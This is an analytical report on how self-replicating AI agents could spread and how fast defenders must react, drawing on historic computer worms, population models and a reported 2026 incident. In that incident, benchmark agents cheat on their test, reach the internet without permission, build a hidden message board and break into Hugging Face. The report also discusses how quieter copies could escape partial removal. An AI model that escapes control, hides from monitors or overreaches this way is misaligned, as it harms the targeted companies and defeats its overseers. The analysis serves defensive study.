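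The University of Toronto worm initially spread at a roughly constant speed instead of accelerating, so it did not follow the logistic curve. A shortage of targets can't have been the main limit while most machines were still uninfected. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports seven generations in the trial with the longest line of descent. Seven doublings from a single copy would have produced 128 copies, several times more than the network could hold.

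Some machines were harder to attack than others, and most new copies shared the same few graphics processors, so they added little computing power. The logistic equation treats all machines as equally easy to attack and all copies as equally productive, so it probably overstates how fast copies would fill a network of varied machines.

Defenders can also bend the curve by making each attempt less likely to succeed or each copy less likely to last. Crawley and Tanaka build both effects into the growth rate. For agents that work independently, they write

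r = (κq − μ) / τ

where τ is the time one attempt takes and q is the chance that it succeeds. A success adds κ agents on average, and μ is the share of existing agents that disappear during the same time. The population grows only if q is larger than μ/κ.

Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of adding one agent, and 10% of the existing agents disappear per attempt time. The population then grows by a net 30% in that time. If better detection raises the loss to 25%, net growth falls to 15% and the doubling time doubles, so the window more than doubles. A measure like this removes a share of the agents, however many there are, whereas the response team in the earlier examples removes a fixed number per hour, which matters less as the population grows.

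Crawley and Tanaka keep κ and μ constant in their model. They note that κ would have to vary with population size if machines or credentials became scarce, and that μ would too if larger populations were easier to detect. Both changes seem likely, and both would slow growth. But defences that improve after the window has closed have to deal with a much larger population, and software repairs often take a long time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* recounts that a patch for the flaw used by the WannaCry and NotPetya worms in 2017 had been available for months before either spread.

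### Why one copy often dies out

The window formula treats growth as smooth, which is reasonable for a thousand copies but not for one. If the owner of the only infected machine happens to switch it off, the population is gone, whatever its doubling time would have been.

A *birth-death process* is the usual way to model this kind of luck. Each copy makes new copies at an average rate b and disappears at an average rate d, independently of the others. If d is 0.8 times b, the population grows on average, but a single copy still has a probability of 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, of disappearing before it makes another copy.

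Let x be the probability that a population starting from one copy eventually dies out. Either the copy disappears first, or it makes another and both of the resulting lines die out, which has probability x². So

x = 0.444 + 0.556x²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.8, and the smaller one is the probability of extinction. Four out of five such populations therefore die out on their own, even though the average population grows. In general, the probability of extinction is d/b when the rate at which copies disappear (d) is lower than the rate at which they appear (b), and 1 otherwise.

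Extinction is much less likely with several starting copies, because every copy's line has to die out. The probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, with five copies, about 11% with ten, and about 1% with twenty. Starting with twenty copies also skips the first 4.3 doublings, so if the agents doubled every 53 minutes, a team that can remove 500 an hour would have about four and a half hours instead of eight.

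Populations often die out early, which helps responders, but those that survive are larger on average than the formula predicts. If the average across many populations is 100 copies, and four out of five have already fallen to zero, the remaining ones must average 500. The window for stopping a surviving population will therefore typically close a doubling or two earlier than the formula predicts.

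The same reasoning applies to agents that start other agents inside an operator's own systems. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) treats them as a *branching process*, which counts successors by generation. Here b is the number of attempts each agent makes to start another, and a reviewer approves each attempt with probability p, so each agent has an average of b × p successors. If that average is one or less, the population is certain to die out. With an average of two, the population reached 100,000 agents in 90% of the simulated runs. With an average of three, it did so in a median of 11 generations.

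A reviewer can therefore refuse most requests and still lose control. If each agent asks ten times, approving 15% of the requests gives each agent 1.5 successors on average. The reviewer would have to approve fewer than 10% to be sure the population stays small. Someone who saw only the 85% refusal rate might reasonably think the controls were working.

For agents that break into outside machines, the number of successors each copy launches depends on how many attempts it can make before somebody removes it. In Palisade's experiments, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B launched a successor in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need sixteen attempts on average to replace itself, or about twelve hours at 45 minutes per attempt. If defenders usually found copies sooner than that, the population would die out. An agent with Opus's 81% success rate would need one or two attempts, so defenders would have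 to find its copies within about an hour.

These extinction probabilities hold only if copies disappear independently, which they may not do when they share a weakness. If twenty copies run on twenty hijacked servers with different owners, the 1% figure is roughly right. If the twenty copies use the same stolen API key, the provider can stop them all by cancelling it, and their chance of dying out is much closer to that of a single copy.

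## What fast computer worms showed about human reaction time

Computer worms are the best available test of these formulas, because they copied themselves across the real internet while researchers measured them. The researchers monitored blocks of unused addresses. These addresses should receive no legitimate traffic, so the traffic that does arrive gives a good estimate of how fast a worm is spreading.

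David Moore of CAIDA, a San Diego centre that studies internet traffic, co-wrote the main papers measuring three worms. The Code Red figures come mostly from *Code-Red* (2002), by Moore, Shannon and Brown. The SQL Slammer figures come from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, and a follow-up journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). The Witty figures come from *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (2004), by Shannon and Moore.

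| Worm | Doubling time | Machines infected | Time to reach most vulnerable machines | What people had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | About 37 minutes | More than 359,000 | Under 14 hours | Patched, restarted or cut off a few machines |
| SQL Slammer, January 2003 | About 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | 10 minutes for over 90% | Nothing that limited the spread |
| Witty, March 2004 | Not measured | About 12,000 | About 45 minutes | Too little to stop it, though a patch was available |

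Code Red began attacking Microsoft's web server software on 12 July 2001, 16 days after Microsoft released a patch. The first version spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected 2,000 machines a minute at its peak. It stopped at midnight only because its author had programmed it to.

Restarting a machine removed Code Red but didn't fix the flaw, so the worm could reinfect it immediately. Many machines were infected while their owners were still installing the patch. When the worm became active again on 1 August, it reached about 275,000 addresses in a day.

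Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, six months after Microsoft had released a patch for it. The whole worm fit in a single 404-byte packet, which was enough to infect a machine. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, whereas Slammer kept sending without waiting. Early on, each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. After about three minutes, the worm was using so much of the network's capacity that it slowed itself down.

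Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This was unusually easy because the traffic was simple to recognise and few important services used the same port. Blocking it relieved the congestion, which had disrupted flights and cash machines, but by then the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect. If Slammer had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, Moore and colleagues think that just identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days.

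Witty attacked security software, including firewalls, one day after the flaw became public. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, a head start of almost seven doublings. They suspected that the attacker had a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) found that the worm initially targeted a US military base. How the worm got its head start is still disputed, and Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) rejects CAIDA's explanation.

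The count of Witty's victims is uncertain too. In *Witty once more*, a post from the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) considers 12,000 too low because many infected machines crashed before they could be seen or sat behind other firewalls. After twelve hours, half of the known infected machines had stopped spreading the worm. This was only partly due to responders, because Witty was overwriting its victims' hard disks and many of the machines crashed.

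The published doubling times may be somewhat too long. Moore and colleagues fitted Code Red's growth with a rate of 1.6 new infections per infected machine per hour, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes by the formula in the previous section. They seem to have reported the average time an infected machine took to infect one other, which was about 37 minutes. The population doubles sooner because newly infected machines also infect others. Slammer's 8.5 seconds looks like the same kind of figure, in which case its doubling time was about six seconds. The correction doesn't change whether people could have stopped either worm, but the time one copy takes to make another is important for defenders.

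### Why a worm could spread in minutes

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002), published five months before Slammer, argued that a worm could infect most vulnerable machines in minutes.

The argument begins with the logistic curve, which fitted Code Red's spread well. A worm that guesses addresses at random spreads slowly at both ends of this curve. At first there are few copies, so reaching the first 10,000 machines takes up most of the outbreak's duration. Near the end, copies keep trying machines that already have the worm.

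A worm could avoid much of this waste if it started with a list of likely targets and its copies divided the work. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that did both and tried addresses ten times as fast as the simulated Code Red reached nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. Staniford and colleagues estimated that a worm with a complete list of targets might need less than thirty seconds.

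Slammer spread faster than the 15-minute worm without any such planning, because it was a very small program that sent out copies of itself very fast. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a slide presentation of the findings, reports no sign of a prepared list.

### How quickly a block had to start

People reacted too slowly to stop the worms. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used simulations to work out how fast they would have had to be.

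"Internet Quarantine: Requirements for Containing Self-Propagating Code" examines blocking a worm's traffic because repairs took too long. After Code Red spread, it took sixteen days for most owners to fix the flaw the worm exploited, and thousands still hadn't done so after six weeks. Blocking could at least hold a worm back until owners made the repairs.

The simulated worm was modelled on Code Red. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. A defence counted as fully effective if the worm had infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. The reaction time included detecting the infection, informing everyone taking part in the defence, and switching on the block.

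Moore and colleagues ran at least 100 simulations for each setting and required the defence to work in 95% of them. They didn't rely on averages because a worm that by chance spreads faster early on stays ahead. After four hours with no defence, the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but the 95th percentile was 80%.

They compared two kinds of block:

- **Address blacklisting** rejects all traffic from machines that defenders know are infected. Every new infection needs a new entry on the list.
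- **Content filtering** rejects any traffic that contains the worm's code, whoever sends it. One description of the worm, called a signature, covers every copy.

If every machine on the internet took part, blacklisting worked only when it blocked each infected machine within 20 minutes. Content filtering had to take effect within two hours of the start of the outbreak.

The threshold was 20 minutes because an infected machine took about that long, on average, to infect another. It tried ten addresses a second, and about one address in 11,900 belonged to a vulnerable machine. If defenders block machines within 20 minutes, each one infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out, like the branching processes in the previous section; otherwise it keeps growing. In the simulations, infections rose steeply as the reaction time increased from 20 to 30 minutes, and with a reaction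 time of two hours the worm infected every vulnerable machine within a day.

A content filter can start later because it stops all the copies at once. The worm spreads freely until the filter starts, so the filter only has to start before the worm infects 1% of the machines, or 3,600. Starting from a single machine, that takes about twelve doublings. The simulated worm doubled roughly every 14 minutes, so an average outbreak would take about 2.7 hours, and some would take less by chance.

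In the simulation, keeping infections to 10% for a worm that tried 100 addresses a second required a reaction within three minutes by blacklisting or 18 minutes by filtering. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer tried 4,000 addresses a second but had fewer machines to find, so its speed was equivalent to about 830 attempts a second in the simulation. Even with filters on every machine in the world, filtering would have had to start within roughly two minutes to contain it as well, and the real filters took up to an hour.

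### How much of the network had to take part

Nobody could expect every machine to join such a defence, so Moore and colleagues repeated the simulation on a map of 11,582 separately run networks, placing the vulnerable machines where Code Red had found them. The filters again started after two hours.

When the customers of 75% of these networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because large providers also carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest alone could intercept about 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines.

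Faster worms got through even very small gaps in the filtering. Filters at the 100 largest providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, yet a worm making 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18% of the machines. Starting the filters sooner, even in under a second, didn't help, because the worm could keep using the few unfiltered routes.

Containing a worm only as fast as Code Red would have required dozens of competing companies to block the same traffic within two hours. They would have needed to agree on this before the outbreak.

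### What people could still do

The researchers concluded that people could prepare the defences but software had to operate them. Moore and colleagues wrote after Slammer that there was "no conceivable way" for system administrators to respond to threats this fast.

This is hard to dispute for Slammer but seems a little too strong for Code Red. Engineers at the security company eEye had analyzed the first version of Code Red overnight, six days before the main outbreak. The second version was almost identical, so a filter based on their work would probably have stopped it. Two hours might even have been enough for people to switch the filter on, if the large providers had already installed it and agreed when to use it.

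Someone also has to decide in advance how much harm a block may do, because two minutes is not enough time to argue about it. Blocking the channel Slammer used did little harm, but if the worm had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more damage than the worm. Detection errors add to the harm, since blacklisting can cut off machines that were never infected.

The Witty worm infected the computers of people who had bought security software, which is about as much as anyone could ask of an ordinary user. They had one day to install the update. Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on users to patch their own machines had "failed spectacularly" and called for protection that didn't depend on users acting.

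Over the following years, automatic updates and firewalls that refuse unrequested connections became common. Schneier on Security's *Internet Quarantines* describes products that admit a computer to a private network only if its patches and antivirus software are up to date. It also discusses a proposal by Microsoft's Scott Charney for internet providers to isolate infected computers until someone cleans them. People set the rules for these defences, and software then applies them at any hour.

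Preparation left fewer machines exposed, but it did not get rid of worms. *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion among network operators, includes the complaint that Code Red and Slammer stayed around and that providers generally treated worms as a network capacity problem. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya still spread to many machines that nobody had updated.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

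Slammer's speed is a poor guide to how fast AI agents could spread if they have to copy their own weights. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a connection that uploads at one megabit per second could send 280 copies of the worm every second. The same connection would need 11 days to send one copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is 119 gigabytes. Slammer could also run on any machine that had the flawed database software, while the model needs two expensive graphics processors.

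Code Red spread at a pace closer to that of AI agents. An infected machine took about 37 minutes to infect another, and the agents in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves. The similarity is a coincidence, because Code Red spent its time guessing addresses, while the agents had to break in and move a large file. In either case defenders would have hours to respond, which is enough for a prepared team but not for one that must first find out whom to call. The University of Toronto worm, at up to 33 hours per generation, would leave more time.

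Agents that copy only their text files avoid the large transfer, but they still need time for model calls. The Toronto worm made hundreds of these calls per target, which would take several minutes even at one second each. An agent with valid login details could skip many of them, so it might be considerably faster than Code Red, though it is hard to see how it could match Slammer.

Slower spread can also be harder to notice. Each machine infected with Code Red tried about eleven addresses a second, most of them useless, and the researchers measured this traffic. An agent that studies one target at a time produces much less of it. Staniford and colleagues warned that worms could spread slowly within normal traffic and escape systems that look for sudden bursts. If agents spread this way, defenders may lose most of the available time before they know there is anything to block.

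The biggest difference between worms and agents is that agents can change their method. Content filtering gave defenders two hours because every copy of the worm looked the same. In a footnote, Moore and colleagues consider a worm that keeps changing its code. In the worst case, defenders would need a separate signature for each infected machine, and filtering would work no better than blacklisting. For the simulated worm, this would cut the available time from two hours to 20 minutes.

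An agent that writes new attack code for each target is close to that worst case. Defenders would then have to find every copy before it makes another, instead of distributing a good signature once.

Agents may also correct the kinds of mistakes that limited the worms. Code Red's first version spread poorly for a week, until someone fixed how it chose addresses. Kumar and colleagues found that a similar mistake kept Witty from reaching about 10% of the vulnerable machines. Nobody fixed it during the outbreak. An agent that noticed it wasn't spreading could try a different approach, as the Toronto worm did after failed attacks.

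But changing the attack code doesn't change the model the agents run on. The company behind a commercial model can still cancel stolen keys, and most downloads of public weights may come from a few websites. These companies and websites are in much the same position as the large internet providers in the simulations, because much of the traffic passes through them. They lose that position once the agents have their own copies of the weights and pass them directly to one another.

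## How cooperation between agents can turn decline into growth

Each copy of the computer worms Code Red and Slammer worked alone. A thousand copies found victims faster than one, but they were no better at breaking into any particular machine. AI agents can divide up a hard job and share what they learn, so a large group may succeed where a small one fails. In Crawley and Tanaka's model of this effect, the same agents, facing the same defences, could die out if there are few of them and multiply if there are many.

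### Agents that work alone

For agents that work independently, the model uses the growth rate given earlier, here written for the whole population of N agents:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

As before, τ is the time one attempt takes, q is its chance of success, κ is the average number of agents a success adds, and μ is the share of existing agents that disappear during that time. A population of any size grows only if q is larger than μ/κ. Suppose a success adds one agent and 20% of agents disappear during each attempt. If agents succeed 15% of the time, a population of 100 gains 15 agents and loses 20, while a population of 10,000 gains 1,500 and loses 2,000. Both shrink at the same rate, so a developer could test one agent to learn whether a large population would grow.

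### Agents that work together

Now suppose that all N agents make one attempt together, with a chance p(N) of success, and that a success adds κ agents for each of them, or κN in total. The equation becomes

τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ)

The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call pcrit. Because p(N) rises with the number of agents, a population that is too small to grow might grow if it had more members.

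To estimate how fast p(N) rises, they treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed share of the cases that have failed so far, but it also multiplies the work by a fixed factor, because each action leads to several others. If twice as many agents do twice as much useful work, every doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by the same percentage:

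p(N) = 1 − (1 − pref) × (N/Nref)^(−β)

Here Nref is the number of agents in some test, and pref is the success rate there. The exponent β, the collaboration gain, measures how much adding agents helps. In the tree, β = ρ / ln B, where B is the factor by which the work grows at each level and ρ is the rate at which deeper search solves the remaining cases.

The critical population size, Ncrit, is the number of agents at which p(N) equals pcrit. Setting them equal gives

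1 − pcrit = (1 − pref) × (Ncrit/Nref)^(−β)

and solving for Ncrit gives

Ncrit = Nref × ((1 − pref) / (1 − pcrit))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. This looks reassuring because the population would shrink unless they succeeded 20% of the time, the rate needed to replace their losses. With a β of 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the failure rate by only about 2.4%, but nearly five doublings lower it from 90% to 80%. A population of more than about 463 agents would therefore grow.

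The threshold is very sensitive to these numbers because 1/β is nearly 29. If the true success rate of the 16 agents were 8%, the threshold would be about 870, and if it were 12%, about 240. The laboratory would need roughly 900 trials to measure a 10% success rate to within two percentage points. Defenders also benefit from this sensitivity, because removing agents fast enough to raise the required success rate from 20% to 25% would raise the threshold from 463 to about 2,900.

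If the tested group already succeeds often enough to replace its losses, it grows without further help. If κ is no larger than μ, the population shrinks even when every attempt succeeds.

### The Allee effect

The idea comes from ecology. Animals show an Allee effect when they do better in a larger population. In 1932, the ecologists Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver, which is poisonous to them, survived longer in a group than alone. People had long assumed that crowding mainly hurts animals because they compete for food and space.

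A weak Allee effect makes a small population grow more slowly than a larger one, while a strong Allee effect makes it shrink. For example, the last few animals of a species may die out in a good habitat because they can't find mates or defend themselves. Crawley and Tanaka predict a strong Allee effect for cooperating agents.

Such a threshold can help people stop a population. Biologists have studied similar thresholds as a way to contain gene-edited organisms, since a few escapees would fall below the threshold and die out. A small group of escaped agents might also die out, unless a larger group helped it.

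### How the threshold changes the time available

If small groups shrink, a population has to start above the threshold or get there some other way in order to grow. An operator could lose control of a large fleet at once, or agents could recruit others that are already running, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board in July 2026. In either case, responders would not have the early hours when only a few copies exist.

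But growth just above the threshold is slow. Suppose the agents in the example add p(N) × N agents an hour on average and lose 20%. A population of 1,000 would gain about 21 in the first hour and take about 23 hours to double. A population of 10,000 would double in less than eight hours. Because the doubling time gets shorter as the population grows, responders who estimate it early will overestimate how much time they have.

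If the population began at 1,000 agents, a team that can remove another 500 agents an hour would have nearly two days to start. If it began at 5,000, the team would have less than five hours. If it began at 10,000, the team would already be too late, because the population would gain more than 800 agents in the first hour.

Responders may not have to find every agent, because a population that falls below the threshold should shrink on its own. They could also cut the agents' communications. If 800 agents were split into two groups of 400 with no contact, both groups would be too small to grow. But they could shrink slowly, since 400 is close to the threshold and each group would take about two and a half days to halve.

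### How much larger groups improve

In the largest test, Zhan, Song and colleagues (*Agensh*, 2026) gave groups of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. The agents chose their own tasks, with no central agent assigning work. They posted their findings in a shared record, messaged each other about overlaps and merged their code.

On the five hardest programs, the share of tests that the rebuilt software passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of them, a document converter called pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Fitting the equation for p(N) to the first and last figures in each case gives a β of about 0.026 for the five programs and 0.056 for pandoc, so the 0.035 in the example is a reasonable guess.

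The agents also organised themselves more as the groups grew. In the group of 128, two agents agreed on a procedure for checking and merging code, and others later adopted it. In the group of 1,024, some agents specialised in merging other agents' work. This self-organisation makes it less likely that a large group would need a central controller that responders could shut down.

The test-pass rate counts a partly finished program as a partial success, but an agent that completes only 55% of the steps in a break-in adds nothing to the population. Cooperation might make complete break-ins much more likely by slightly improving the odds at each step, or it might not help at all because one step stays too hard for any number of agents.

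Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents passed the 30% mark within half an hour, 32 agents within an hour and eight within an hour and a half, while one agent hadn't passed it after two hours. Crawley and Tanaka keep the duration of an attempt constant. If larger groups finish sooner, they lose fewer agents during each attempt, so the threshold would be lower and growth above it would be faster.

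There is much less evidence on cyberattacks. OpenAI published results for one, four and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working attack for a known software flaw. Crawley and Tanaka fitted a β between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In their example, that range would put the threshold between about 90 and about 1,800 agents.

Even this range is uncertain, because each fit uses only three group sizes and OpenAI reported neither the number of trials nor the margins of error. Many other curves would fit the same points but diverge for larger groups. The agents in these tests also weren't adding members to a population. OpenAI's mathematics fleet of about 10,000 agents was about 600 times as large as the biggest group in these published cyber tests.

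On SEC-Bench Pro, 16 agents produced only about four and a half times as much text as one agent. They may have worked efficiently, or most of them may have contributed little.

### When the threshold moves or disappears

The result depends heavily on how many agents a single success adds. Crawley and Tanaka assume that this number is proportional to the existing population. That makes sense if the agents steal a master password that lets each of them start another agent, or write attack code that works on millions of identical devices, but less so if they break into one server with room for one copy.

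Suppose each success adds ten agents, no matter how many took part. If the population loses 20% of its members per attempt, it can't stay above fifty, because a population larger than that loses more than ten agents each time.

Agents would often do better alone in such a situation. If the example's curve also holds for a single agent, that agent succeeds about 0.8% of the time, so 463 agents working separately would average nearly four successes per round. Working together, they would have a 20% chance of one success. Cooperation is worthwhile only if a joint success gives access to many more machines than an individual one.

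A joint attempt also succeeds or fails for every agent at once. Suppose a success adds one agent for each existing agent, and 20% of the existing agents disappear either way. At the threshold, the population has a 20% chance of growing by 80% and an 80% chance of shrinking by 20%. The average population size doesn't change, but after one success and four failures, the expected result of five attempts, the population is about a quarter smaller.

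This population would need 463 agents to grow on average, but about 7,800 to grow in a typical run. The difference nearly disappears if each success adds only a few percent to the population, because good and bad luck then have time to balance out.

The model also assumes that coordination costs don't outweigh the help from extra agents, and that losses stay at the same percentage as the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka work out several kinds of coordination cost. They mention that larger populations could be easier to detect but don't calculate the effect. The last three rows below therefore extend their example, with κ set to 1 and losses starting at 20%.

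| Change to the example | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| None | Above about 463 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents (as N^0.72) | Above about 1,714 |
| A shared bottleneck makes useful work level off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
| Unavoidable congestion makes useful work fall above 1,500 agents | Between about 761 and 2,610 |
| Losses rise by one percentage point each time the population doubles from 16 | Above about 30,000 |
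| Losses rise by two percentage points each time the population doubles from 16 | None |
| Losses rise by one percentage point for every 1,000 agents | Between about 570 and 7,400 |

Detection makes a large difference because cooperation adds only about two percentage points to the success rate each time the number of agents doubles. A two-point rise in losses cancels that gain. In the last row, the population grows at first but settles at about 7,400.

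Larger populations are probably easier to notice because they make more connections, use more hardware and involve more machine owners, any of whom might complain. One discovery can also help defenders find other copies. But if responders can remove only a fixed number of agents an hour, losses may stop rising as the population grows.

Depending on β, a bottleneck can be harmless or can prevent growth. In the example, no population grows if β is below about 0.026, which is just above the lowest value fitted to the cyber data, 0.025. The agents could avoid much of any congestion by leaving some members idle or splitting into independent groups.

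A population also can't cross a threshold of 463 if only 300 suitable machines are within reach. And if new agents run on weaker models than the originals, as the copies installed by Claude Opus did, average ability falls as the population grows. The equation leaves out this effect because it holds the mix of agents constant.

It also lets the success rate approach 100% if there are enough agents. Some machines may resist any number of attempts with a given model, as about ten of the 33 in the University of Toronto experiment did for a week. If too many targets do, the success rate may level off before it reaches pcrit, and adding agents would then not turn decline into growth.

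Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and say it isn't meant to make precise predictions. The model doesn't establish that current agents have a threshold, or whether any current population is near one. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to measure success at larger group sizes, since a test with 16 agents can't answer these questions.

### Notes from earlier generations

A population can also become more capable without getting larger if agents leave notes for their successors. In Anthropic's October 2026 tests, the small model Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation of agents reading their predecessors' notes, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. These rates probably refer to getting the model to run on unfamiliar hardware, which is only one stage of making a working copy.

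Setting up a model on an unfamiliar device is slow, so a note with the right commands could save every later agent from repeating the work.

Digital Trends compares this to the ideas of Lamarck, a naturalist who thought animals passed on traits they acquired during their lives. Agents can literally do so by copying a text file. Agents that copy only their instructions and notes, and rely on a model elsewhere, pass on almost nothing but such files. An Alignment Forum post, *personality self replicators*, treats these agents as a separate concern from models that copy their own weights.

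Suppose each successful attempt adds one agent, and half the population disappears in the time an attempt takes. Over that time, the population shrinks by 5% if 45% of attempts succeed and grows by 34% if 84% succeed. To go from decline to growth, the agents don't need to work together on an attempt or have a better model, but the population has to survive long enough for the notes to help.

Notes could also lower the critical population size for cooperating agents. If notes raised the 16-agent group's success rate from 10% to 15%, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90. At a 20% success rate, even the 16 agents would replace their losses. A population below the critical size therefore may not stay below it while responders wait for it to die out.

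Notes that agents keep in shared storage remain after the agents are removed. But defenders who find the notes can learn which machines and methods the agents use, and bad notes can mislead every agent that reads them.

Anthropic ran its tests under controlled conditions, and outside experts disagreed about how worrying they were. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying the study had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He objected mainly to treating a small model on cheap televisions as a security crisis. His objection is fair, but it gives no particular reason to doubt that good notes help the next agent.

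### How partial removal could favour copies that hide

In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, a theoretical biologist who writes as alexwasburne says that the start of self-replication on Earth made further evolution possible. Grey and Segerie apply a similar idea to agents, warning that copies that hide better will outlast the others. If responders remove only some copies, they could unintentionally select for the ones that are hardest to find. This reasoning comes from biology, and no one has observed the effect in AI agents.

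Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and 100 of them are quiet, meaning that they use less of each machine's capacity and send less traffic than the other 900, which are noisy. Responders search for copies at regular intervals, and each search finds 90% of the noisy copies and 20% of the quiet ones. The surviving copies double in number before the next search, and each new copy behaves like the one that made it.

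| | Noisy copies | Quiet copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After the first search and regrowth | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| After the second | 36 | 256 | 292 |
| After the third | 7 | 410 | 417 |

The responders seem to be winning at first, because the population falls by about 70%. But their first search removes 83% of the copies they face, their second 57% and their third only 29%. The share falls because most of the remaining copies are ones their method rarely finds. These copies increase by 60% between searches.

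Selection can make the agents harder to find only if copies inherit whatever makes them hard to find. A copy that survives because its instructions limit how much traffic it sends will pass those instructions on, but surviving because a machine's owner is on holiday gives later copies no advantage. Agents could also notice which copies disappeared and change their behaviour deliberately, which would be faster than selection.

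A copy that avoids contact with other agents is harder to trace but gets less help from them, so the copies best at avoiding removal may benefit least from a large population. If the quiet copies increased by only 20% between searches instead of doubling, responders who found and removed 20% of them each time would slowly reduce their number.

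## How long it took to notice and stop agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that the attackers were its own agents. Both companies and a group of outside investigators published detailed accounts, which give real figures for the response times assumed in the earlier examples.

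The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks seem impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, left their test environment, and attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the test worked.

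This was recruitment rather than self-replication, because OpenAI had launched all the agents. They came closest to replicating when they installed a program on Hugging Face's servers. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the program kept restarting itself on eleven machines. But it seems to have been an ordinary script that carried out the agents' commands, not a new agent.

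Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

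Three hours after one agent posted the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. Their number had doubled about every 31 minutes, close to the fastest copying that Air and colleagues measured. But after six hours it had reached only 76, since agents can recruit only those that are already running and happen to find the board. On 11 July, the share of active board users taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. People noticed the attack much more slowly than agents joined it.

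### The signs OpenAI saw before the attack

Another message board had started two months earlier, on an internal server that supplied the agents with software packages. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the internet access, but the board stayed in use until July.

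On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI had therefore detected the problem within about a day but decided to let the agents continue. Its report doesn't explain why, but ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a network scan may have looked like part of the test.

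A week after the alert, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it stopped working. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that someone had broken in with administrator rights. They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July, they started a new server with the known flaw blocked and the old messages gone. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

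OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The first agents in the investigators' records started at about 21:00 (all times are UTC). Agents reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, so the repairs had kept them off the internet for about three hours.

By that afternoon the agents had also built a new message board. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board was in use, and it thinks this training probably made the idea of building a board more obvious to the agents. Wiping the server deleted the messages but didn't undo the training.

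### From the first outside access to the disclosure

On 10 July, the agents found working Hugging Face access keys that users had accidentally made public. At 04:38 the next morning, one of the production servers that run Hugging Face's public service returned internal data to them. They ran their first commands on a production server at 16:07, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of servers.

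Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack. noze reports that these warnings were given too low a priority, so nobody connected them during the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts connected them and exposed the break-in. These accounts can both be true if the system connected the warnings only after the attack.

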